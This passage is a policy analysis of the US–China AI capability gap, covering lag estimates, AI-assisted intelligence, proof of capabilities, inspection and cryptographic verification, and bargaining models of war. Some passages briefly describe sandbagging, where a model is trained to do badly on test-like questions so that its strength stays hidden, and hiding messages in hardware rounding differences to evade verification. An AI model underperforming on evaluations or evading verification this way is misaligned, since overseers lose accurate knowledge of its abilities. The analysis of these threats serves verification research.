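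In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated how far open-weight models trail the leading closed models in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. One simulation, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier, but on the long attack it only matched one released almost seven months earlier.

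The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, covers more subjects. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used a statistical method from school examinations that gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. The chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two scores. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times as high. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses much the same method.

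Epoch AI's estimate is an average over the days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better. Its *Open-weight models* also lists an October estimate for cyber skills alone.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, five subjects | about 8 months |
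| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI interpreted them | The same model, on tests DeepSeek reported | about 2 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models against best closed models | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 (counted from release dates) | GLM-5.2 against American models | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
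| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. On a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. The best models answer nearly every question correctly on many public tests, so these tests make any gap look small. Developers may also train their models towards public tests. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, which cannot be compared directly with a lag in months.

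The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch counts an open model as level if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's lengthens the lag from four months to six. AISI's upper figure is also too favourable to DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the long simulated attack than a model released seven months earlier that was not itself at the frontier.

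These are also minimum estimates of what each model can do, since a more skilful user may get more out of it. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower before CAISI adopted a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them.

A general ranking can hide how good a model is at the skills that matter most to a rival government. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). The same month the British and American AI institutes tested how well Kimi K3 could turn software flaws into attacks. It never gained full control of the target software in 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).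 Its overall cyber score was based only on that test, so it is less certain than the others. By mid-September newer models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth on the index.

Good results may also come from copying. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Several Chinese laboratories deny it. If the accusation is right, a strong Chinese model is evidence of how quickly its developer can follow, but not of whether it could lead. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the gap might grow to nine months as American companies blocked distillation and rented chips became scarce. It also noted that Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates its index, so the new method may account for part of the apparent widening.

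### Whether AI analysis shrinks private information

Intelligence agencies already use AI in this kind of work. In 2025 Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images, said that the agency had begun circulating some AI-generated reports that no human had worked on. Counting objects in images suits AI because people can check the count, but judging what a rival's laboratory will achieve next is closer to forecasting.

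AI systems do fairly well on forecasting tests. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported an error score of 0.101 for the best language model it had tested, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. On the trend at the time, models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026. But these tests use questions whose answers later become public. Analysts who study a rival's secret projects seldom learn whether they were right, so they and their AI systems get little feedback to correct their errors.

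An imperfect estimate can still help. In the earlier hidden-weapon example, where war costs each side 0.1, B put A's chance of winning at 0.5 when it was really 0.8, so no deal was possible. If AI analysis raised B's estimate to 0.65, B would concede up to 0.75 and A would accept 0.7, so they could settle even though B's estimate was still too low.

Avoiding a race that leaders expect to do little harm takes far more precise estimates of a rival's progress than avoiding a war, because the bargaining range is much narrower. Published estimates of DeepSeek V4's lag range from two months to eight, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate a side's chance of winning from a lag in months. Better analysis of public evidence is therefore more likely to prevent a war that both sides would find ruinous than to stop a race whose harms they doubt.

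AI analysis is also little help in judging resolve, the other thing that states hide. The size of a data centre does not show how much risk Xi would accept to stop an American breakthrough, or how long Trump would hold to a slowdown that American companies disliked. An AI system can read every speech a leader has given, but leaders know that rivals read their speeches and may use them to mislead.

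A good estimate can still fail to persuade the other side. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which protects it against the charge that it picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. But CAISI belongs to the same department that restricts chip sales to China, so Beijing has reason to distrust its figures. Chinese officials could themselves repeat many of the tests on the Chinese models, but not all of them, because some of the most informative questions are secret.

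### Hidden models, decoys and spies

Comparisons of released models are misleading if the two countries release them on different schedules. If a Chinese developer used to publish each model three months after finishing it and now waits nine, its measured lag grows by six months even though it is working as fast as before. American companies also hold models back, so Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap.

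A developer that is hiding its progress can look the same from outside as one that is struggling. Reuters reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that Z.ai had postponed its releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. That may well be true, but a developer that was keeping its best model secret would also postpone releases and could give the same explanation.

A developer can hide its strength more easily than it can exaggerate it. It cannot easily make a weak model answer hard questions the model has never seen, so private tests expose exaggerated claims. But a strong developer can release an inferior model, or train a good one to do badly on questions that look like a test. States have traditionally exaggerated their power. In 1955 the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign guests more than once to make its fleet look larger. But if a rival might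 sabotage whoever is ahead, as Hendrycks and his colleagues expect, the leader gains by appearing to lag, and tests of released models are poor at detecting this deception.

Using AI to estimate a rival's progress gives the rival a new way to deceive. Its government could use AI to write thousands of plausible papers, job advertisements and engineers' forum posts that point to the wrong project. A human analyst would read a handful and might notice something odd about them, whereas an automated system might count them all as evidence. Checking claims against things that are hard to fake, such as power use, would help.

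If Washington and Beijing used similar AI systems, the systems might make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, would presumably make this worse, because the copy learns the original's mistakes.

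Two governments can still reach a deal when their AI systems make the same mistake. If both systems put A's chance of winning at 0.7 when it is really 0.6, and both governments believe them, the two sides can settle on a share for A between 0.6 and 0.8. B gives up more than it had to, but the two sides don't fight. The greater danger is that both systems overrate whichever country is the rival. Each government would then believe the other was closer to a breakthrough than it really was, and each might cut safety testing to keep up. Because the systems could share the same errors, agreement between an American and a Chinese system would be weak evidence that either was right.

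Spies could learn what public evidence cannot show, and AI agents that break into computer networks could make spying much cheaper. But access that lets an agent read a laboratory's training results may also let it corrupt them. A Chinese company that found an American agent in its systems could not tell whether it was there to spy or to prepare an attack, and Beijing would have reason to assume an attack if it thought Washington meant to sabotage Chinese AI. The two governments are planning an incident channel for accidents, but automated spying could also trigger it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely trigger.

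### Tests that would settle the question

A blind trial could measure how much AI improves estimates of a rival's progress. A developer would let researchers record what its unreleased models could do on a given date. Analysts with AI, analysts without it and an AI system alone would then estimate those capabilities from outside evidence available on that date, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the record. The researchers should repeat the trial with a team trying to mislead the analysts, since a method that works only on honest developers is of little use against a rival. They should also measure how confident the analysts were, because a government is more dangerous when it is wrongly certain than when it admits it does not know.

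Forecasting Chinese models' scores would be an easier test. Before each major release, an AI system would predict the model's CAISI score from the developer's chips, staff, papers and earlier models, and CAISI would publish the prediction with the result. A dozen releases would show whether the system did better than assuming that the usual lag would continue. But testing whether it could detect a model that was never released would require a developer willing to open its records.

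## Showing what an AI can do without giving it away

A developer that keeps its best model secret could end a rival government's uncertainty about the model by showing what it can do. But the rival will discount a claim made without proof, and it may learn from any proof how to copy the capability or defend against it.

In the hidden-weapon example, there is a limit to how much A can reveal and still gain from proving its strength. A's true chance of winning is 0.8, B puts it at 0.5, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Without proof they cannot agree, and A gets 0.7 by fighting. Suppose A proves its strength, but B learns enough from the proof to lower A's chance of winning. If they then settle in the middle of the bargaining range, A's share equals its reduced chance. A should therefore offer the proof only if it lowers that chance by less than 0.1. Similarly, if A expects to lose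 only 0.01 by racing, it will race on rather than give away more than 0.01 of its advantage. A proof that leaks a little could still avert a war, but it might leak too much to stop a race if leaders expect to lose little by racing.

### Why proof is costly

The economist Kenneth Arrow found the same problem in the market for ideas. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) observed that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost". A cautious buyer may instead pay the average value of such information, so the seller of an unusually good idea gets too little. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) imagine an American agent offering to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB will not pay until it has checked the names, and after that it has no reason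 to pay. Patents partly solve this problem for inventors, but no court would stop the United States or China from using what it learned from the other's demonstration.

States have one advantage over Arrow's seller, who eventually has to hand over the idea. A government only needs its rival to believe that the AI works. *NDAI Agreements* (2025), which proposes that AI agents for buyer and seller inspect an invention inside a sealed computer, uses the example of John Harrison, the eighteenth-century clockmaker whose watch let sailors find their longitude. Harrison could also show that his watch worked by sending it on a voyage with its case shut. Even so, British officials wanted to see the mechanism before they paid him in full, because one good watch did not show that other makers could build more. A rival that sees an impressive result from an AI will also ask how it was done.

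Revealing a military secret carries a further risk, because a rival that cannot copy a weapon may still learn to counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long (2020) studied capabilities that work only while they stay secret. Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal them. Green and Long argue that doing so can help a state in a long peacetime rivalry, since an adversary makes no concessions to an advantage it does not know about. They expect a state to reveal a capability when it could duplicate that capability if necessary and doubts that the rival can find a countermeasure. Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Holmes (2020), reviewing their work in *Article Review 145*, writes that Soviet submarines withdrew to protected waters near home as Western methods of finding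 them improved.

By these two tests, an AI's ability to find software flaws is safer to reveal than the flaws themselves. If the United States showed China an unknown flaw in a Chinese system, Chinese engineers would patch it, perhaps within days. But the AI could find others, and China would learn only that it should protect its software better in general. A state could therefore reveal a few flaws to prove that its AI can find them. A new training method is much riskier to reveal, because a rival that understood it could use it at once.

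For weapons, Holmes suggests showing that a missile can hit a ship at a certain distance while hiding the technical data. For AI, that would mean showing results while hiding weights and methods. But Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state can disclose a capability to make rivals spend money defending against something they only partly understand. Any government that knows this will treat a voluntary demonstration with some suspicion.

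B can also learn from A's silence. Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, and A can prove it reliably and without any downside. If A says nothing, B assumes the average of 0.65, so A proves its chance if it is 0.8. B then knows that a silent A has a chance of 0.5 or 0.65, which gives A reason to prove a chance of 0.65 too. A therefore stays silent only if its chance is 0.5, and B learns A's chance in every case. Economists call this unravelling. It breaks down when proof leaks secrets or when the leader fears sabotage, because the strongest may then stay silent too.

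### When inspection exposes too much

Sometimes a government needs to prove that it is not building something. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states seldom manage to do so. In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another wants assurance that it has not. An agreement to allow inspections must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspectors catch cheating often enough to deter it. The security requirement is that they do not learn so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement.

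The amount of inspection a deal needs depends on how quickly a cheating state could succeed. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to the inspected state, a secret programme costs 2, and success would be worth 60. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period, cheating brings an expected gain of 4 before counting the possible loss of the deal. Deterring it therefore takes at least a 40 per cent chance of losing the deal. Success would end the deal, which accounts for 10 of those 40 percentage points. To provide the other 30, inspectors must catch one in three of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If AI raised the chance of success to 15 per cent and nothing else changed, they would have to catch about 65 per cent.

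Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the inspected state was cheating, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors also see other things, which is an obstacle because their government cannot credibly promise to ignore them. A problem of private information therefore becomes a commitment problem.

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The remaining doubts contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared inspectors would find its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each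 superpower could monitor on its own.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has mattered. But a leader who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can blame the danger of spying, so the documents may exaggerate that danger. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) gives politics a larger role, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's work on nuclear verification. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven, but neither figure came from seismologists. Opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, and they treated even a remote possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject it.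 The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

An AI developer has a harder time than a shipyard proving what it can do without revealing secrets, because the evidence that would satisfy inspectors is often on the same computers as its most valuable secrets. The available methods of proof differ mainly in how well they separate the evidence from the secrets.

### Demonstrations through results

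B could send A a set of unpublished problems and give it a day to answer. Correct answers would prove that A has some way of solving such problems in a day. If B already knows the answers, it learns little else. For example, B could plant a flaw in a large program and ask A to find it. Planting a flaw is easier than finding one, so B can set problems that its own AI can't solve. A should return only the answers, since B could train its own models on A's reasoning. B's choice of problems also shows A what B worries about.

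B still could not be sure what had solved the problems. A might have used a large team of experts, or a model rented from someone else. Setting thousands of problems with a short deadline would make it difficult to rely on human experts. The method also works only where an answer is clearly right or wrong, which excludes military planning and much of scientific research.

A developer can also publish results that it chooses itself. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published in October 2026. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a Chinese mathematician can confirm them without trusting OpenAI. The manuscripts don't include the model's weights or training methods. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes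 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A collection of successes does not by itself show how often the model failed, or how much computing and human help each success took.

Developers can show an AI's mathematical ability by publishing new theorems, which benefit everyone and rarely pose a threat. Publishing a new cyberattack, however, arms other attackers and lets the victims repair the flaw. Developers can therefore publish most freely in the fields that matter least to the military balance, and rivals have to guess how well the AI's skill carries over to military uses. That guess can be badly wrong. Kimi K3, for example, had a high general ranking but performed poorly at hacking.

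Every demonstration of this kind sets a lower bound on what A can do. A correct answer proves that A can solve that problem, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that it can't, because A may have held back, used the model badly or kept a stronger one elsewhere. To prove an upper bound, A would have to show that none of its models could exceed it, however they were used. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) describes a similar difference in testing whether a model will reveal a secret. A single prompt that draws out the secret shows that the model leaks, but certifying that it doesn't requires proving a limit on the chance of a leak for every prompt in a declared set.

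Published results and solved problems can help a state get a rival to concede more, but they cannot help it prove that it is nowhere near a breakthrough, which is the proof a rival considering sabotage or preventive war needs most.

### Outside testers and AI auditors

A neutral team could test a secret model directly. If the team chose the questions, watched the model answer them and tried different prompts, the developer would find it harder to cheat or hold back. If the team reported only scores, the rival government would learn little about how the model works. The testers would learn more, though. They could train an imitation on a large enough set of answers, and a site visit might show them which chips the developer uses and how it connects them. The rival's spies could also join the team, as Iraq feared with UN weapons inspectors.

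Tests can also leak the examiner's secrets. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers involve sensitive national security information that could reach the partner, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* A question about the hardest step in making a weapon, for example, can reveal which step that is. Bucknall and his co-authors think rivals could work together more safely on verification methods and shared protocols. Two rivals could develop a method together without opening their laboratories to each other. Bucknall and colleagues point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists cooperated on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests during the Cold War.

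An AI auditor could replace the human team. Both governments would agree on its questions in advance. The auditor would read the developer's training records and test results, ask for anything that seemed to be missing, send a short report to both sides and delete everything else. An audit could establish more than a test could, for instance that the records contain no evidence of a stronger model than the one on display. But the audit would depend on the developer handing over complete records, and a developer with something to hide could keep a second set.

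An AI inspector, unlike a human one, might be able to forget what it has seen. Schlegel and Sun treat a credible promise to forget as a solution to Arrow's paradox. If a buyer's AI is certain to forget an idea unless the buyer pays for it, the seller can safely show it the idea. But forgetting is hard to guarantee. A has to trust that B did not keep a copy of what the auditor read, and B has to trust that A did not tamper with the auditor. A trusted execution environment could in principle reassure both. It is a sealed area of a processor where outsiders can check which code is running but cannot read the data. However, Schlegel and Sun list known attacks on such hardware, including some that recover secrets from its timing or pattern of memory use.

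Even an auditor that forgets everything it inspected reveals information through its reports. One answer about whether a model's score exceeds a certain level reveals little, but a rival that can keep asking can halve the remaining possibilities each time, so ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one score among a thousand. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns that a series of routine statements of compliance could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival's AI could combine them with satellite images, hiring records and power use, and a future AI might extract more from the same stored reports. The parties would have to agree on the number of questions before the first report, and the owner would still have to worry about what the answers might reveal later.

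### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A would publish a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. B would send a question, and A would return the model's answer with a proof that the sealed weights produced it through the agreed calculation. B's computer would check the proof. B would then know that the same model had answered every question, with no help from A's staff, and would learn nothing about the weights beyond what the answers suggest.

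Producing these proofs takes much longer than producing the answers. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cut the proving time for GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, to less than 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than one system from the year before. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported just under 15 minutes for models with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving the answers to 1,000 questions would take about ten days on the same equipment. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, although it uses only a small part of them for each word, and today's models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A government might pay for one short examination, but probably not for continuous monitoring.

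Faster computers would not remove every limit on verification. An ideal check would be quick for the verifier and private for the developer, according to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), but the paper cites earlier work showing that quick verification has limits even when privacy does not matter. Those limits apply to computations that consult an outside source whose workings the proof cannot cover. This may include AI agents, the systems governments most want to know about, when they search the web or call other programs.

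Rerunning a sample of the work is simpler. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the owner of the computers states which calculations it has performed, and an outsider then chooses some to rerun. If 300 of 10,000 declared calculations were false, an outsider who reran 100 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. AI chips often round slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so a cheat can blame a mismatch on rounding or hide messages in the small differences. Software that makes every result exactly repeatable removes that excuse, so each check gives a clear pass or fail. In its V4 model report, DeepSeek describes software of this kind and claims that it slows the chips very little.

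However, the checker needs the model itself to rerun a calculation, so both sides would need a machine that they trust to hold it. The method also covers only the calculations that the owner declares. A zero-knowledge proof has the same gap, because it can prove that one sealed model answered the questions but not that the developer has no other model. Governments would also have to agree on how much doubt to accept, which, as Daley points out, no protocol can determine.

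### Keeping training apart from military work

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), are more optimistic about inspection when its purpose is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They accept that general arms control for AI would probably fail, because civilian and military uses are almost indistinguishable and AI will spread through both. They think a project to build superintelligence is different because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and would play no part in the rest of the economy until it succeeded. States could keep military secrets from inspectors with "relatively minor efforts", such as not training these models at sites that run AI for the armed forces.

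They also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race. With payoffs close to theirs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. The threshold is this low because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, the threshold would rise to one in two, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. In Drexler's figures, a state scores more by seeking domination whatever its rival does, so trust would not be enough. Katzke and Futerman reply that a lone winner would still risk war, losing control of its AI and a collapse of its own political system, but a leader who discounts those dangers would see no reason to hold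 back.

Separating civilian and military sites would keep an inspector at a civilian training centre from learning which targets a military AI was studying. But it would not protect the training methods, because the inspector would be close to them. Daley adds that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so separation would mean dividing work that companies now move freely between machines. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly a country could gather computing power in a crisis.

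Katzke and Futerman concede that their case weakens if developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites, or if better methods shrink the largest runs. A more serious problem is that models can now gain abilities without further training by using more computing power when they answer. A state that kept its military computers off limits could use them to get more from a model that inspectors had already approved. Separation could therefore work for a ban on very large training runs, at least while those runs remain large and concentrated, but it would do much less to show how capable a country's AI is.

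### Measuring proof against leakage

Two friendly laboratories, or the British and American AI institutes, could test these methods in a blind trial like the one for outside analysts, without waiting for a treaty. One laboratory would apply each method to the other's unreleased model, while a separate team tried to exploit everything the method disclosed, for example by improving its own model or building a defence. That team should be free to repeat its questions and combine the answers with public information, as a government would. The trial would measure how much each method improved estimates of the model's abilities and how much advantage it gave away.

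Daley calls for tests of this kind and mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. He notes that an international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods for the treaty that banned all nuclear tests. AI changes too quickly for that, so he recommends short rounds of testing that governments can revise.

In some rounds, the laboratory holding the model should also hide a stronger one, without telling the examiners which rounds those are. If the examiners usually found the stronger model, governments could show that they were not close to a breakthrough. If the examiners usually missed it, even an honest state could not prove that it wasn't hiding one.

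## Uncertainty that both sides share

Even perfect proof of what today's models can do would leave both governments guessing about later ones. Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, whether the next large training run will succeed, or how much a lead in AI would help in a war. This shared uncertainty differs from private information because neither side has the answer, so spies and inspectors can't uncover it.

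### Agreeing on an average

Shared uncertainty does not by itself prevent a deal. Suppose A's chance of winning a war is either 0.4 or 0.8, depending on whether a new kind of military AI works, and both sides think these are equally likely. Both then put A's chance at 0.6. If war would cause each side losses worth 0.05 of what is in dispute, they can settle on any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65, just as they could if they knew the chance was 0.6.

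Bargaining can fail when the two sides weigh the possibilities differently. If A thinks the AI is three times as likely to work as to fail, A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and wants at least 0.65. If B thinks the reverse, B puts A's chance at 0.5 and will concede at most 0.55. No division satisfies both, even though neither has private information.

The wider the range of possible outcomes, the smaller the disagreement needed to close the bargaining range. In this example, the range closes once A's probability that the AI will work exceeds B's by more than 25 percentage points. If the two possible values were 0.55 and 0.65, no difference of opinion could close it. With the original values, if the rivals are racing and each expects to lose only 0.01 by doing so, a difference of just over five points is enough.

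A deal can also fail later, when the uncertainty ends. Suppose A and B agree that A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. If the AI then works, A could get 0.75 by fighting, so it breaks the deal. If the AI fails, B could get 0.55 by fighting, so B breaks the deal. No fixed split would hold in both cases, because 0.75 and 0.55 add up to more than 1.

Taylor (2024), in *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty*, models this problem with a government and a rebel group that have no secrets from each other. The government offers a division of the country's wealth, chance then changes the rebels' strength, and either side may accept the division or fight. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the wealth and the two sides start out equally strong. An even split holds as long as neither side's chance of winning can rise above 62.5 per cent, because fighting is then worth at most 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 of the original wealth.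 If each side's chance could rise above that level, no division guarantees peace. Even when a safe division exists, the government may risk war to keep a larger share. It offers the rebels enough to satisfy them whatever happens only when the uncertainty is small. Taylor's government makes only one offer, though, and the division can be revised only by force, whereas Washington and Beijing can negotiate again.

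They could also make the division depend on whether the AI works. Suppose A gets 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it fails. Either way, each side gets 0.05 more than it could by fighting, so neither has a reason to break the deal. This deal also works for the two sides whose different expectations ruled out any fixed division. A expects 0.7 from it, against 0.65 from fighting, and B expects to keep 0.5, against 0.45. Each signs because it thinks it has the better side of a bet. However, they need a test of whether the AI works that both accept, and the test has to produce a result before the AI makes A strong enough to ignore the deal.

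### Why people with the same evidence disagree

Many game theorists would object to letting A and B start with different expectations. Their models usually give rational players a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before either learns anything privately. All disagreement then comes from information that only one side has. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped this assumption in a 2004 article, where two states start with different beliefs about which would win a war fought to the end. Smith and Stam (2006) explain in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that these differing beliefs are one of the basic causes of war in the model.

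Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, replied that this explains little. They argued that saying states fight because they started with different beliefs is like saying states fight because they like fighting. Apparent differences in worldview usually come from education, advisers and experience, which are themselves information.

They also showed that states with a common prior can disagree more than one might expect. Suppose six situations are equally likely, and state A would win a war against state B only in situations 1 and 2. A's intelligence has narrowed the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, and B's has narrowed them to 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at one in three. If both then learn that situation 3 is impossible, A's estimate stays at one in three, but B's rises to one in two. A true report that both received has made two rational governments disagree,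 and a new test result for an AI model could do the same to Washington and Beijing.

The dispute matters for AI tools because if the two governments disagree only because they have different information, they would agree once they had pooled enough of it. If they started with different beliefs, they could pool everything and still disagree until new evidence settled the matter. Smith and Stam's assumption of different starting beliefs seems more plausible for advanced AI than for tanks or warships. Armies have fought many wars and have had time to correct bad theories about them. No country has built an AI that can do all of its own research, and people who have read the same papers disagree about what would happen if one did.

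### Whether rational leaders can both be optimistic

A leader who sees that a rival is willing to fight may have reason to reconsider. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree, they bet on who has the higher number, and each pays a small fee to play. If Alice thought only about her own roll, she would bet with a 4, 5 or 6. But she knows that Bob would not bet with a 3 or less, so if he agrees, her 4 can at best tie. She should refuse with a 4, and so should he. A 5 can then at best tie, so both should refuse with a 5 too. With a 6, Alice could only tie and lose the fee, so neither player bets, whatever they roll.

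In the same way, a government that expects to win should treat its rival's willingness to fight as a sign that it has overestimated its own chances. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war if the sides share a common prior, war happens only when both choose it, and either can choose a settlement instead. The result still holds under some kinds of poor reasoning, such as ignoring unwelcome news, but they concede that it may fail if the sides start with different beliefs. In the example where A and B expect different things of the new AI, each already knows what the other thinks and why, so A learns nothing from B's willingness to fight.

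Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, argue that optimism can cause war even with a common prior. In their model, as in the earlier example, B makes a single final offer to an A of unknown strength. War happens only when B is confident enough to make a low offer and A is strong enough to refuse it. Fey and Ramsay say that such a war is an artefact of the rules, because B learns from the refusal that A is strong and would make a better offer if the rules allowed it.

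Slantchev and Tarar answer that B may still be too optimistic after a refusal. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and B thinks that A's chance of winning is 0.25 with probability 50 per cent, 0.5 with probability 30 per cent and 0.75 with probability 20 per cent. B's best first offer satisfies only the weakest A. If A refuses, B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it faces the strongest A, which is too low for B to gain by making an offer that the strongest A would accept. B raises its offer only enough to satisfy an A of medium strength, and the strongest A fights.

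Fey and Ramsay also modelled a hotline that lets the side content with the existing division restart the talks whenever the other side decides to fight. In this model war never happens, but the contented side never concedes anything, even if both sides know everything. This is unrealistic because a real state that is tired of talking can attack. Similarly, neither Washington nor Beijing can stop the other from building AI by choosing to negotiate. Their proof therefore gives little reassurance about an AI race, but their advice to ask what a rival's confidence implies is still good.

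### Power that may shift

Much of the rivalry over AI concerns who will be stronger in a few years. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied states that grow stronger by investing in arms. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late to prevent. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

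A state's hidden investment in a weapons programme is private information, but even that state is partly uncertain how well the programme will go. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) includes both. In the model, one state works on nuclear weapons while another watches it imperfectly. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. Without a deal, the watching state waits until success seems close and then attacks, sometimes by mistake. Bas and Coe also found that policies meant to delay nuclear programmes or monitor them better may encourage states to pursue nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a rival that trusts its monitoring can wait longer before attacking.

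In a later paper, Bas and Coe found that deals to stop a nuclear programme are most likely when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success. Only sanctions enforce an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. But a late deal has to offer the arming state more, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal. By the same logic, a government might refuse limits on AI now if it expected better terms once its models frightened its rival. That would make the late pivot that Drexler hopes for more likely, but also more dangerous.

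*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives more reason for hope. Most models of commitment problems assume that states know how power will shift. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause war in this model, but less often than in older ones, and tests on historical power shifts and wars support this. The finding is reassuring about rivals whose armies and economies change gradually. It applies less well to a sudden jump in AI, because earlier capabilities would then be a poor guide to the shift.

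### What people with access to the models still don't know

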